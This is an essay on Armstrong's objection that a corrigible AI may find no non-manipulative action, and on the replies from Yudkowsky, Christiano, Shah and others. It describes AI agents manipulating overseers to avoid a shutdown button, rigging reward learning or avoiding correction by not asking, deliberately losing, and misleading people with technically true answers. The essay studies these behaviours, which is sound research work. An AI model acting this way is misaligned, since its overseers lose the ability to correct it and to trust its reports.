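# Stuart Armstrong's objection that a corrigible AI may have no non-manipulative action

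## The 2018 post and the two examples around it

A corrigible AI accepts and assists human correction and keeps people informed and in control. AI safety researchers want corrigibility because they do not expect anyone to specify a powerful AI's goals correctly at the first attempt, and it would let the people in charge find and fix mistakes. Definitions of corrigibility usually also exclude manipulating those people, since they do not really control an AI that can talk them out of correcting it.

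In 2018 Stuart Armstrong, then at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, objected that an AI may be unable to keep to the prohibition on manipulation. A powerful AI influences people whatever it does, and people's values are often too unsettled to determine which influence is proper, so the AI may have no acceptable action. He developed the objection in three short posts on LessWrong, a web forum that hosted much of the early discussion of AI alignment. The first, *The limits of corrigibility* (2018), appeared on 10 April. *Corrigibility doesn't always have a good action to take*, from which the objection takes its name, followed on 28 August and *Petrov corrigibility* on 11 September, according to the *Corrigibility* tag page on LessWrong. The August post is three paragraphs long. It refers to an example from April and adds none, so most of what a reader needs to judge it is in the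 other two posts.

### Two definitions of corrigibility

Armstrong had helped to write the definition he was now questioning. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an agent corrigible if it "tolerates or assists many forms of outside correction", and they list four conditions as a minimum:

1. The agent at least puts up with, and preferably helps, the programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
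2. It does not attempt to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, when they break, or at least tells the programmers.
4. It keeps intact the programmers' power to correct it or shut it down, including when it builds new subsystems or modifies itself.

Three of the four authors, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in California. MIRI presented corrigibility as a new problem area in its announcement, *New paper* (2014).

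The second condition is there because an agent has an incentive to manipulate its programmers by default. Suppose an agent maximises a utility function U, a numerical score over outcomes, but the programmers meant to give it a different function, U\*. Switching to U\* would lead to a worse outcome as measured by U, so the agent gains if the programmers never notice the error or if it persuades them that U is what they wanted all along. Soares and colleagues reject the obvious fix of penalising deception, because the agent would still have a reason to search for ways of swaying the programmers that the penalty's definition of deception doesn't cover.

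They also work through a small model with a shutdown button. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that by default the agent earns 10 if nobody presses the button, and the chance of a press is one half. It can instead spend some effort on making a press less likely, which lowers its earnings to 9 and the chance of a press to one tenth. Let c be what it earns by shutting down when someone does press. The default is then worth 5 + 0.5c and the manipulative action is worth 8.1 + 0.1c, so the agent prefers to manipulate whenever c is below 7.75. They prove that a threshold of this kind exists in general, and that above a second threshold the agent will accept lower earnings to get itself shut down.

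The paper's remark about the model matters more to the later dispute than its theorems do. An action need not be manipulative just because the agent gives something up to take it and it makes a button press less likely. For example, an agent might take extra trouble to ensure that a new subsystem is corrigible, and the programmers, seeing this, might sensibly leave the button alone. Much real manipulation also doesn't have this form. The paper therefore has a formal model of influence over the button but no formal definition of manipulation, and its second condition uses the word in its everyday sense.

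Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, uses "corrigible" more broadly. His 2017 post, also titled *Corrigibility*, describes AI systems that would help him find out whether he had built the right AI and correct his mistakes, keep him informed about what the AI was doing, help him make better decisions and clarify his preferences, and leave him in effective control of his resources. He contrasts this with narrow behaviour such as respecting an off switch.

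A system could meet the 2015 conditions by obeying its off switch, maintaining its safety equipment and otherwise keeping quiet. It would fall well short of what Christiano wants, because he wants an AI to help people decide, and an adviser can hardly help someone clarify his preferences without changing them at least slightly.

Later writers have kept the ban on manipulation without settling how much it rules out. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, describe corrigibility as following a human overseer's instructions "without inappropriately influencing them". Armstrong and his critics disagree almost entirely about which influence is inappropriate. Nayebi (2026) still starts from the 2015 paper and restates its five narrower requirements for an agent with a shutdown button.

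### The valet and the billionaire

Armstrong had criticised Christiano's plan for training strong AI systems with the help of weaker ones. Wei Dai, a regular contributor to the forum, pointed out that he had left out corrigibility, a key part of the plan. Armstrong wrote the April post to try to address that omission. Its working definition of corrigibility, "being helpful to the user and keeping the user in control", is close to Christiano's.

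Armstrong asks the reader to imagine being valet to an ageing billionaire who is writing his will and must divide his money among his grandnephews. The billionaire asks for the family photograph albums to look through while he decides, but he won't have time for all of them. A valet could influence the will for or against one grandnephew by putting a few carefully chosen pictures of him on top. A better valet would bring a representative selection. An even better one would first ask what the billionaire wants to judge his grandnephews by, then choose photographs that are both representative and relevant to that. Even this valet influences the decision, since someone has to choose which pictures the billionaire sees, but his conduct is easy to tell from manipulation.

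Armstrong then complicates the billionaire example. The billionaire claims to care only about whether his grandnephews were kind and considerate, but the valet knows that he also likes flattery. Gentle coaxing could get him to admit this, and the valet could then choose pictures on both counts. Armstrong asks whether the valet should coax him, and whether the valet should select for flattery anyway if he doesn't try or the coaxing fails. In the last variant, only a manipulative style of conversation would get the admission, so the valet must either manipulate the billionaire into an honest account of what he wants or work from an account the valet knows to be false.

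It can also be unclear who the principal is, meaning the person a corrigible agent serves and who may correct it. Suppose the billionaire is going senile, half knows it, and asks the valet to help him decide as he would have in his prime. He is in denial about how senile he has become, and he is badly wrong about what he was like in his prime. The valet might defer to the man as he is now, the man he used to be, or the man he now imagines he used to be. These three could easily write different wills. Armstrong notes that violent mood swings would cause the same difficulty in someone of sound mind. A designer could require the agent always to defer to the present principal, but here the present principal has asked it to consult his earlier self.

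The later argument depends on a different task, in which the billionaire wants to leave his money to a good charity. He has only vague ideas about what makes a charity good, and he wants the valet to teach him the criteria and then help him choose. The valet could push him towards effective altruism (a movement that tries to compare charities by how much good a given sum does), stress administrative costs, appeal to his emotions, emphasise or play down his loyalty to his own group, or put health, animals or economic development first. All of these fit the billionaire's present values and his views on how he should form values, because both are so undeveloped. Whichever the valet picks, he shapes both the donation and what his employer will care about afterwards.

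A representative selection is no longer much help, because the billionaire has no fixed set of criteria for a lesson to sample, as the albums have a fixed set of pictures. Even a carefully neutral survey of charities has to put them in some order, decide how much to say about each and leave some out, and a man without settled views may well end up with views close to whatever he found most vivid. His values are malleable, meaning that they are partly undefined or contradictory and that outside influence can settle them in different ways. Armstrong takes this to be the general problem of working out what people truly value, and it leads him to ask whether to define corrigibility by an AI's methods or by the outcomes it brings about.

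The charity case shows that the billionaire's present values do not single out one lesson as the right one, and that the valet cannot teach him anything without going beyond those values. It does not establish that every lesson would be manipulative, since teachers shape what their pupils care about all the time, often at the pupils' request, and few people think that this alone wrongs the pupils.

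### The post of 28 August

Armstrong wrote his second post to report Yudkowsky's answer to this. The post links to an earlier critique, *The limits of corrigibility*, whose list of incoming links includes both the August post and the one about Petrov.

Armstrong begins by recalling his example, in which the valet has become a corrigible "AI-butler" that could not avoid determining the human's values through its actions. That description fits the charity task but not really the photographs. He then paraphrases Yudkowsky's reply. On Yudkowsky's view of corrigibility, an AI can face a situation where it has no corrigible action and can only say, in effect, "I cannot act in corrigible way here". Declaring this and declining to act can be called abstention.

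Armstrong concedes that abstention makes corrigibility immune to the criticism in his previous post, but adds that it may expose the concept to other criticisms. In his view, anything a powerful agent does will change the future in many ways, including "inevitably manipulating the human", and he doubts that such an agent could stay corrigible without giving up action altogether. He leaves that question for a more thorough analysis.

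So the post consists of a concession and a doubt, and Armstrong offers no argument for the doubt. His word "inevitably" matters a good deal. It is hard to deny that a powerful AI's actions inevitably influence people, in the sense of changing what they believe, value or decide. Within a single clause, Armstrong moves from this claim to the claim that those actions inevitably manipulate people. The second claim is stronger, because manipulation is influence that wrongs people or undermines their control.

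If he is right, though, the problem would affect more than an occasional awkward request. An AI that abstains once in ten thousand conversations is still a usable product with a known limitation, but one that has to abstain from almost everything, because almost everything it could do would manipulate somebody, is corrigible and useless. The practical force of the objection therefore depends on how often the problem would arise at a given level of power, which the post does not indicate.

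### An unclear concept and an empty one

Yudkowsky's reply does answer the objection, though at first it seems only to agree that corrigibility sometimes fails, because a concept like "corrigible action" can fail in two different ways. It is ill-defined if, for some available action, nothing settles whether that action qualifies. It is unsatisfiable in a particular situation if every available action clearly fails to qualify.

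Stalemate in chess is a familiar example of the latter. The rules specify exactly which moves are legal, so the idea of a legal move is clear even though the player whose turn it is has none.

In April, Armstrong criticised the concept of corrigibility as ill-defined. If nothing about the billionaire determines which lesson respects his values, then "the corrigible lesson" has no definite meaning here, and a designer who tells an AI to be corrigible has not told it what to do. Yudkowsky's answer, on the same facts, is that no lesson is corrigible, perhaps because each would decide something for the billionaire that he has not decided himself. The AI then has a definite result to report, but no lesson it can give, so Armstrong could accept the answer as a defence of the concept and still wonder what use the concept was.

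The defence has a problem that the August post does not discuss. An AI must be able to tell that no corrigible action exists before it can announce this. A chess program can list its moves and check each one against the rules. An AI advising the billionaire would need a test for manipulation that gave a clear result for every possible lesson, and Soares and colleagues had no such test in 2015. The LessWrong tag page, last edited in 2025, still describes it as probably "extremely difficult" to specify conditions for manipulation that rule out all the unwanted behaviour. A cautious designer could avoid the need for a sharp boundary by having the AI count every doubtful action as failing the test, but the AI would then abstain more often, and frequent abstention was Armstrong's original worry.

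Chess is also a misleading comparison in one respect. Stalemate ends the game, but after an AI abstains, the person who asked for help still goes on to do something, and what he does may depend on the refusal.

### Petrov's two texts

Armstrong built his third post on that fact. Stanislav Petrov was the Soviet officer who, in September 1983, correctly judged that a satellite warning of American missiles was a false alarm. In Armstrong's version, Petrov thinks the pattern of the attack looks unlikely and has decided not to inform his superiors. His corrigible AI then asks whether he needs advice. He decides that he does, and asks for documentation on malfunctions in computer detection. There are only a few minutes, and the AI can start him on introductory text A or B. Armstrong stipulates that the AI can predict what Petrov will choose after anything it might do.

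| What the AI does | What Petrov then does | His earlier decision | Open to the AI once he has asked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never speaks at all | Does not warn | Stands | No |
| Gives him text A | Warns his superiors, perhaps starting a nuclear war | Reversed | Yes |
| Gives him text B | Does not warn | Stands | Yes |
| Replies that it cannot answer | Warns his superiors, because the exchange has knocked his thinking off track | Reversed | Yes |

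Refusing to answer has the same result as handing over text A. The AI could have stayed out of the matter only by saying nothing from the beginning, and it gave up that option when it offered to help. An AI therefore cannot always stay neutral by abstaining. Armstrong concludes only that, in this scenario, saying that there is no corrigible action may not be the optimal choice.

How much this damages Yudkowsky's answer depends on whether giving Petrov text B is a corrigible action. If it is, the AI should give him text B and has no need to abstain. The case counts against abstention only if giving him either text is not corrigible, so that the AI has to refuse, and refusing then overturns Petrov's decision as surely as text A would have.

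Text B is open to objection even though it leaves Petrov's first decision unchanged. He asked for documentation, and people who ask for documentation usually want it to be able to change their minds. An AI that picked B because it preserves his first decision would be making sure that his reading had no effect. Some of B's appeal also comes from knowing how 1983 turned out. If the missiles had been real and a prompt warning would have saved lives, most readers would want Petrov to have text A, even though every table cell about what he does would stay the same (apart from the remark about starting a war). The reader's knowledge of which decision was correct therefore cannot be what makes one of the texts the corrigible choice.

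The stipulation that the AI can predict Petrov's reaction supports only one part of the case. A refusal can throw Petrov off even if the AI has no idea how he will react, so a designer who relies on abstention has to account for this even in quite weak systems. The charge that the AI decides the matter for him does depend on prediction. Suppose the AI estimated a 55 per cent chance of a warning after text A and 50 per cent after text B. As far as it could tell, its choice of text would shift the chance by five points, and it would have good reason to choose on other grounds, such as which text is clearer or covers the right equipment. If it could not tell the texts apart in their effects, its choice might still change what Petrov did, much as a colleague might by handing him the nearest manual, but it could not be selecting the result.

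An AI with perfect prediction picks the outcome whatever it does, because it knows the result of each text, of refusing and of staying silent before it acts. Before offering help, it could have foreseen that the offer would leave it choosing between a warning and no warning. Checking for such a choice and keeping quiet to avoid it looks like the corrigible policy, but the AI would have known that silence also meant no warning. No adviser predicts people this well across every action open to it. The closer an AI comes to doing so, the harder it is for it to help someone decide without choosing the outcome itself.

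## Armstrong's case and the value-learning work behind it

Armstrong never set the objection out as a single argument, but his posts supply most of the steps. In its strongest form it runs as follows:

1. Every action open to a powerful AI influences the principal, and so does doing nothing.
2. The AI can foresee what each influence will lead the principal to believe, value or decide.
3. The principal's values, including any views on how to form values, do not settle which of these influences is proper.
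4. The AI therefore has to choose, knowingly, something about the principal that the principal has left open.
5. Knowingly choosing this for someone is manipulation.
6. The AI therefore has no action that avoids manipulation, and so no corrigible action.

The first four steps concern only influence. The fifth goes from influence to manipulation, and the August post gives no argument for it. Anyone who rejects the fifth step can accept the first four without accepting the conclusion.

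Most of the technical work behind the argument concerns the claim that people's values are unsettled. Armstrong is not the only one to make this claim. The post *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* calls the manipulability of human desires an unsolved problem and "hardly a new observation" in the alignment literature.

### Methods or outcomes

*The limits of corrigibility* considers two ways to describe manipulation so that a designer can rule it out. One is to list forbidden methods. Armstrong grants that it would be easy to start such a list with tricking people, threatening them, abusing them emotionally and feeding them slanted information. An AI could plausibly learn to avoid these from examples. But the list gives no protection if the AI can get the same result by gentler means. If it could talk anyone into anything in an hour's pleasant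 conversation, no list of incorrigible behaviours would be complete.

The alternative is an outcome test, which compares what the person ends up believing, valuing or doing with some idealised version of it. This test can detect manipulation in the pleasant conversation, but only if the AI knows where the person ought to end up. Armstrong allows two shortcuts. The AI could work out a range of acceptable outcomes and stay within it. Or it could learn what someone's values depend on without learning the values themselves, as if it knew that a person should value whatever is in a certain safe but had not seen inside. He thinks either shortcut would still require almost all the work of establishing human values. Once the AI knew those values, it could pursue them directly, so he concludes that strong corrigibility would then add little.

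The last step is too hasty, because an AI that has learned someone's values can look much like one that has confidently learned slightly different values. The power to correct an AI is therefore worth having until people can tell which kind they have built. Armstrong's dilemma does show that an outcome test does not remove the need for value learning.

### Why behaviour does not reveal values

A theorem supports his pessimism about that problem. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked whether a machine could work out what people want by watching them. Most methods assume people act optimally, apart from random noise. But people make systematic mistakes, so an observer has to infer both what they want and how well they pursue it.

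The paper represents what a person wants by a reward function R, which scores each action in each situation. A planner p represents the person's reasoning, including any biases. It takes a reward function and returns a policy, which specifies what the person does in every situation. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the person's actual policy π if p(R) = π.

For any policy π and any reward function, there is a planner that maps the reward function to π. The proof is trivial, since a planner can ignore the reward function and always return π. More observation would not help identify the reward function, because the theorem already assumes that the observer knows π perfectly.

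One of the paper's examples is a hand of poker. Alice holds a full house that only one unlikely hand could beat, but Bob has been playing as if he has that hand. She calls. She may want money and expect to win, going by the odds, or she may want Bob and expect to lose, going by his confidence, in the hope that winning will flatter him. Her call fits both goals, even though they are exact opposites in this hand.

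Scientists usually deal with an excess of explanations by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that outputs a given pair, and they find that three absurd pairs are among the simplest:

| Planner | Reward function | Implied account of the person |
|---|---|---|
| Returns π whatever the reward function | Zero everywhere | Wants nothing and just behaves this way |
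| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for doing what π does, 0 otherwise | Is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what they do |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for doing what π does, 0 otherwise | Is perfectly anti-rational and hates everything they do |

These are the degenerate pairs. They are simple because applying the planner to the reward function in any compatible pair produces π, and a short program can build any of the three from π. In a reasonable programming language, each is therefore at most slightly longer than the simplest compatible pair.

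Reversing both halves of the correct pair gives (−p, −R), which also predicts the same behaviour and is about as simple, but implies that the person wants the opposite of everything they actually want. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that any account people would find reasonable is much more complex than the simplest one that fits the behaviour. They argue for this but don't prove it. Even if the conjecture is false, simplicity can't distinguish the correct pair from its reverse.

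A wrong guess could have serious consequences. Using an earlier result by Everitt and colleagues, the paper shows that an AI with no assumptions about human rationality cannot avoid this risk by choosing a cautious policy. For any policy it follows, there is a candidate reward function under which its shortfall is at least half the worst possible.

An AI could thus record every choice the billionaire ever made and still need assumptions from elsewhere about which of them were mistakes. The paper calls these normative assumptions. People must share many of them, since they often agree about what somebody else wants and where he is going wrong, and a designer might be able to supply them to an AI. The theorem limits what an observer can learn from behaviour, but it does not show that the person's values are unsettled, and Alice may still know perfectly well what she wants.

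The psychology studies that Armstrong and Mindermann cite are better evidence that people's values are unsettled. Schuman and Ludwig found that the order of questions affects how people assess their own values. Slovic and Tversky found that people disagreed about the rational choice in a well-known puzzle about gambles, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other answer. An AI that chooses the order of the questions and which arguments people hear has considerable power over people like these.

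The paper's appendix also contains something close to a formal outcome test. Given a planner and a reward function, an AI overrides the person's reward function if it puts them in a situation where their behaviour scores badly by that function. A manipulative advertisement does this, unlike an informative one. Even if an observer could identify the right planner and reward function, the definition has no neutral baseline. An AI that fails to make someone perfectly rational therefore also counts as overriding them, and an AI can do better on the test by taking control from anyone who reasons imperfectly. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their formalism does not yet capture "mental integrity" or "self-determination".

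### Rigging the answer

An AI could also keep asking people what they want as it works. Its own actions then affect what it learns. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) analyse agents that learn a goal while pursuing it. Such an agent may rig the learning process, meaning that it steers the process towards a goal that is easier to satisfy.

Their running example is a child choosing between banking, worth 10, and medicine, worth 1. The child asks one parent and adopts whatever goal that parent names. Suppose the mother is certain to say "banker" and the father "doctor". The child then chooses a career by choosing whom to ask, so the process is riggable. The child would ask the mother even if doing so lost the child a point under either goal, because the remaining 9 is more than the 1 from asking the father.

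Now suppose each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other. The chance of "banker" is then one half whichever parent the child asks. This process is unriggable, meaning that the expected reward function (the average of the candidates, weighted by their probabilities) is the same whatever the agent does. Yet if the parents disagree, the choice of parent still decides the career, though the child can't tell in advance which career each choice will lead to.

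If the parents always agree, asking merely reveals a fact that was there already. The process is then uninfluenceable. In general, a process is uninfluenceable if some fixed rule links each possible environment μ to probabilities over reward functions, and the agent's history h matters only as evidence about which environment it is in:

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h), summed over all environments μ.

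Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but the reverse does not always hold. For any unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable one that gives the same expected reward function after every complete history, though it may need a larger set of possible environments. An agent can still exploit the original process. In the paper's chess example, a coin toss decides which colour an agent plays, and the agent earns a reward if that colour wins. Before the toss, the agent may reverse the reward so that it earns the reward if its own side loses. Each colour is still equally likely to be the rewarded one, so the process is unriggable, but the agent reverses the reward because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

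An agent can also rig the learning process by not asking about its goal. In a simulated version of the career example, the agent can predict that both parents would say "doctor", but until it asks, it counts both goals as equally likely. It therefore stays away from its parents and goes straight for the money, which avoids correction without deceiving anyone. Its nominal score is 4.9, but its score by the correct goal is −0.1.

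An uninfluenceable learning process needs something to learn that doesn't depend on how the AI asks, and the billionaire's values about charities are too malleable to provide it. A designer could stipulate a target instead. Armstrong and colleagues suggest telling an AI to pursue the goal that somebody would have written in an envelope an hour from now if nobody had switched the AI on, which the AI can't influence. But the billionaire asked for a lesson, and an AI that served the choice he would have made without one would be ignoring his request.

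The paper also concludes that a learning process which people can modify while it runs "will almost certainly be riggable". This conflicts more directly with corrigibility, since much of what people want from it is the ability to change a running AI's goal.

### Removing the motive

If people keep that ability, the AI can probably steer them, but a designer can try to remove its reason for doing so, which is the idea behind indifference. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) illustrates this with a robot at a concert. The robot is meant to give wristbands to people old enough to drink, and it later earns rewards by serving anyone who has one. If it maximises its total reward, it gives wristbands to everybody, including teenagers. That earns it an average of 0.99 per customer, while giving them only to people who look old enough would earn about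 0.50.

Their remedy is to give the robot a corrective reward when it changes jobs, equal to what it could still have earned under its old reward function minus what it expects to earn under the new one. The robot then gains nothing from the extra wristbands and goes back to judging customers by how old they look.

An illustration with invented numbers shows what indifference leaves untouched. An AI has to ask its principal a question, and the answer will give it either goal A, worth 10 to it, or goal B, worth 1. With wording X the principal chooses A with probability 0.9, and with wording Y with probability 0.1. The expected values are:

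- Wording X: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 1 = 9.1
- Wording Y: 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9

The AI gains 7.2 by using X. A designer can cancel the gain by giving the AI an extra 9 whenever the answer is B, which makes both wordings worth 10. The AI then has no motive to prefer either wording, but it still has to use one, and the principal's answer still depends on the wording just as much.

Armstrong says much the same in *The limits of corrigibility* about a group of techniques he was working on. Besides indifference, they include countering rigging, making an AI's answers informative and accurate, and using adversarial agents to expose the hidden drawbacks of an outcome. He writes that the techniques can at best turn manipulation into "a random walk rather than a goal directed process".

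That could still be a large improvement. Suppose the AI asks 100 such questions, and each answer of A moves the principal's values one step towards A while each answer of B moves them one step back. If the AI always uses X, the values move 80 steps towards A on average. If it chooses the wording by coin toss each time, the average movement is zero, and the values typically end up about 10 steps from where they started.

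However, compensation still allows the AI to break ties by a fixed rule instead of at random. An indifferent AI might settle every tie by using the shorter wording. If the shorter wording is always X, the principal's values move the same 80 steps, even though the AI has no motive to move them.

Armstrong still recommended the techniques for moderate corrigibility, as "training wheels" for AI advisers that people use while they work out an adequate reward function. Armstrong and O'Rourke likewise treat indifference as a step towards corrigibility, in which an agent would actively help people guide it towards better rewards.

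### Armstrong's later statements

In a discussion of the Petrov case with Christiano, Armstrong said he knew of one version of corrigibility that made sense. In that version, the AI looks explicitly at what the person's preferences will end up being and tries to minimise rigging of the process that forms them. He was more hopeful about resolving the contradictions in people's preferences as a whole than in their preferences about corrigibility alone.

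In 2019 he extended the complaint to "low-impact" AI, which is meant to do its task while changing little else. He imagined a system with four outputs. Three turn on coloured lights, and the fourth either starts a nuclear war or turns on a yellow light, but the system's makers can't remember which. Anyone would call the war high-impact and the light low-impact. Under a utility function that assigns yellow lights an extremely low value, the light would be high-impact and the war low-impact. To exclude such a function, a designer has to build in something about what people care about. Armstrong held that corrigibility has the same problem, and that no agent is corrigible in a general sense independent of human judgement.

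He also conceded that defining corrigibility is strictly easier than specifying a full set of good values, because people who disagree about morality agree much more about how a corrigible agent should behave. He still expected the definition to be the hardest part of the work. But if people with different values can agree on most of the definition, designers could use it before anyone has settled which values are right, and corrigibility would then add more than he had allowed in April 2018.

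A later post that he developed with Rebecca Gorman, *Knowledge, manipulation, and free will*, departs further from the original argument. Armstrong supposes that Petrov would have decided differently about the missiles if he had eaten eggs that morning instead of porridge. A butler AI has to serve him some breakfast or let him go hungry, and it may know how each option would affect his decision. Armstrong now argues that serving eggs without knowing their effect is not manipulation, and that learning of the effect does not make it so. The problem arises when someone chooses the breakfast in order to determine the decision. Avoiding manipulation therefore seems to him to require a form of indifference, in which the AI knows how it affects people's decisions but ignores that influence when it acts. He adds that it will be important to define this indifference exactly.

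This drops the step from knowingly influencing someone to manipulating them, and with it the August post's claim that a powerful agent inevitably manipulates people. It leaves the premises about influence, foresight and unsettled values in place. In April 2018, indifference could at best make manipulation random, whereas here a suitably indifferent AI does not manipulate at all.

One commenter doubted that disregarding an effect makes an AI innocent of it. Someone who gives a child a lethal weapon that looks like a water gun is responsible for the resulting deaths, even though the child freely pulls the trigger. If the AI knows that serving eggs will lead to a nuclear launch, serving them can be terrible without being manipulation of Petrov in Armstrong's later sense. Another commenter thought an aligned AI should steer Petrov away from starting a war. Armstrong agreed that saving the world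 was clearly good, but said that he and others value some degree of non-manipulation and that ideas like corrigibility need it.

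## How defenders of corrigibility reply

Armstrong's critics mostly accept that a powerful AI influences people whatever it does. They reply either that the principal's values still give the AI guidance or that knowingly choosing an influence does not amount to manipulation. Christiano argued both points, in comments under *The limits of corrigibility* and in the discussion of the Petrov case.

### Choosing a text on its merits

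Christiano answers the Petrov case with a process test, which judges influence by how the AI exerted it and whether the principal endorses that way of deliberating. Petrov wants an introductory text that makes true claims, gets to the point quickly and engages his sympathies only in ways he endorses. These criteria don't depend on which decision the text will lead him to, since otherwise he would have no need to read it. Christiano wants the AI to compare A and B on the same criteria, not to reason back from what Petrov will do after reading each one.

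Christiano's reply denies the third step of Armstrong's argument, that nothing in the principal's values settles which influence is proper. Armstrong answered that Christiano had merely gone up a level, from Petrov's preferences to Petrov's preferences about how to deliberate, which are if anything less consistent. He expected that definite preferences at the next level up would not exist "except in a few philosophers". The AI would have to pick some conception of good deliberation and impose it.

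Christiano rejected that description. Petrov's opinion about whether a text is accurate and useful is an opinion about the text, and Christiano saw no reason to think it was undefined. He added that Petrov already has an ordinary preference for a third option over both of the others, which is to get whichever of the two he would pick after thinking for a while.

Christiano seems to be right about most choices of this kind. People who can't say what they ultimately value can often still recognise a more accurate manual. But Petrov's criteria may conflict. If manual A is more accurate and manual B is quicker to read, he has to weigh accuracy against speed, and he may never have thought about how to do that. The AI would then have to choose the weighting for him, and in Armstrong's scenario that choice would decide whether Petrov warns his superiors. Armstrong's reply holds for such cases, though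 they are much rarer than his general claim suggests.

Armstrong also objected to ignoring the outcome. He argued that if neither Petrov nor the AI looks at the conclusion, it may come from a random walk, or from optimisation pressure hidden in the definition of a good process. He compared the proposal to failed ideas in AI safety that check whether each step sounds good but overlook that the result may be extinction. Christiano answered that people often think about a problem without knowing the answer, and that this doesn't make their thinking a random walk. He said they are under great pressure to get the answer right, but nobody is starting from the answer and working back to the reasoning that would produce it.

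His reply works well for the question of whether missiles are coming, because that question has a correct answer and an accurate text on detection faults makes a careful reader more likely to reach it. But the question of what makes a charity good may have no correct answer for the billionaire's thinking to converge on. Two equally accurate lessons could then leave him with different lasting values, neither closer to any truth, and the process test would approve both.

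### Asking the AI what it is trying to achieve

Christiano also thought it didn't matter that the hour-long persuasive conversation in Armstrong's example was pleasant. If asked whether he wanted his AI to choose its actions in order to make him value X without his knowing, he would say no. A designer can therefore look at what the AI is trying to do, rather than having to either list bad methods or specify good outcomes.

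Christiano proposed testing whether an AI is corrigible by having the user ask what it is trying to achieve in the conversation. If it says that it wants him to believe X, he tells it that it has misunderstood what he wants, and a corrigible AI changes its behaviour. An AI that conceals its aim has to give a dishonest or unrepresentative answer, and further questions are likely to expose inconsistencies with its other answers, which it can hide only with more deception. Experiments could therefore show whether an AI is corrigible or is maintaining "an elaborate web of lies". Christiano hoped to base a definition of corrigibility on this distinction because he saw no blurry ground between the two. He granted that nobody had yet defined the concept precisely or found a training method that would ensure it.

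Armstrong called this a better version of corrigibility than any he had seen, but he thought it trivial to mislead someone with truthful answers. An AI trying to manipulate what the billionaire wrote in his will could say that it was trying to let him write the will to the best of his abilities, as its programming specified. "That wouldn't even be a lie", Armstrong noted. The answer is vague enough to fit either a fair or a slanted selection of photographs. The billionaire could ask which pictures the AI had left out and why, but he would have to think of it. Armstrong was fairly hopeful that researchers could make AI systems' answers accurate and informative. He also objected that the check does little for the charity lesson, where the AI has to determine what the billionaire prefers.

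Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, addressed that case with a motive test, which judges influence by what the AI was trying to achieve. He thought that basically any of the lessons Armstrong listed would be corrigible if the AI had no ulterior motive. For example, urging the billionaire to focus on administrative costs would be corrigible if the AI did it because it had noticed that he is very frugal, but incorrigible if it did it to make charities easier for itself to evaluate.

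Shah thus denied the fifth step, which infers that an AI manipulates people if it knowingly chooses how to influence them. He admitted that researchers had no good definition of an AI's motivation and no good way to test for bad motives, but thought the problem looked tractable. He expected that people could train an AI in a way that gave them high confidence, though not proof, that it was corrigible.

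The frugality example works because a fact about the billionaire favours one lesson. If he is also sentimental and devoted to his home town, a well-meaning AI has a reason to give each of three lessons, and the motive test gives it no way to choose among them. Shah suggested that the AI should ideally list every approach it expects to convince the billionaire and ask which he endorses. That gives him back much of the choice, though the AI still has to word the list.

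Shah's AI can avoid the impasse Armstrong feared even if no single lesson is best. Armstrong was looking for a rule that picks out the corrigible lesson, whereas Shah's rule only tests whether a particular lesson wrongs the billionaire. Several lessons may pass, and the AI can give any that do. It still shapes his values, though, so its good intentions will do little to reassure anyone who cares mainly about what those values become.

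### Setting the prediction aside

One commenter on the Petrov case asked whether the problem was that the AI knew the result. An AI that couldn't predict Petrov's decision would give him the more informative text. The commenter argued that prediction alone doesn't take the choice away from Petrov. If people can make choices in a deterministic universe, where a hypothetical being could foresee them, then Petrov can make his own decision even though the AI knows what he will decide after reading each text. But if the AI takes the result into account when it picks a text, it is choosing between a future with a warning and one without, so the decision is no longer Petrov's alone. The commenter therefore proposed that the AI choose by other features of the texts, which would need no sophisticated technology.

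This reply accepts that the AI foresees the effect of its influence but denies that foresight makes the influence manipulative, much as Armstrong later did in his example of Petrov's breakfast. The danger remains that the AI will knowingly let a nuclear war start. A designer could add an exception for disasters, but the AI would then steer Petrov whenever it judged the stakes high enough, and high-stakes decisions are the ones people most want to keep under their control.

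Another commenter suggested that the AI predict what Petrov would tell it to do in such a situation if he were asked under no time pressure, and then do that. This contradicts the third step, since a calmer Petrov may have settled views on matters that the hurried one has left open. It also transfers authority from the officer on duty to an imagined version of him, as in the case of the billionaire who wants to decide as he would have in his prime. The substitution is more plausible for Petrov, because he is only short of time and could probably recognise the calm answer as his own.

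A third suggestion is that the AI give a reason for refusing. Someone who consults a radar expert learns nothing if the expert says only that he can't answer, but learns that the evidence can't distinguish a glitch from a real signal if the expert says it is inconclusive. The commenter would therefore have the AI tell Petrov that its texts are inconclusive and won't help him, instead of using Yudkowsky's declaration that it has no corrigible action. Petrov may then be less likely to lose his train of thought. But the AI can honestly give this answer only if the texts are inconclusive, and under Armstrong's stipulation it can predict this answer's effect too.

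### Corrigible to whom?

Christiano is confident partly because he thinks small errors in a corrigible AI correct themselves. Most agents prefer to build successors that share their own preferences, so if an AI inherits a distorted version of what its overseer wants, the distortion tends to persist. A corrigible AI instead wants its successors to share the overseer's preferences. Even if it knows those preferences only approximately, it can tell that the overseer would want the approximation to improve.

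Christiano's 2017 post describes corrigibility as a broad basin of attraction, meaning that if designers make an AI corrigible enough, it will help them make it more so. Small initial errors could then be corrected. An AI that cooperated only because it shared the overseer's long-term values would lack this protection, since a slight divergence in values would make the two adversaries.

The basin depends on the AI being able to predict what its overseer would object to. Christiano thinks an AI doesn't need a very accurate model of people to know that they want the off button to work and don't want it to lie to them. Yudkowsky suggested that such judgements look easy only to humans. Christiano disagreed, arguing that judging whether a plan misleads someone is objectively easier than devising the deception. In Armstrong's charity case, however, the billionaire may not object to any of the lessons,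 and then predicting his objections would not help the AI correct itself.

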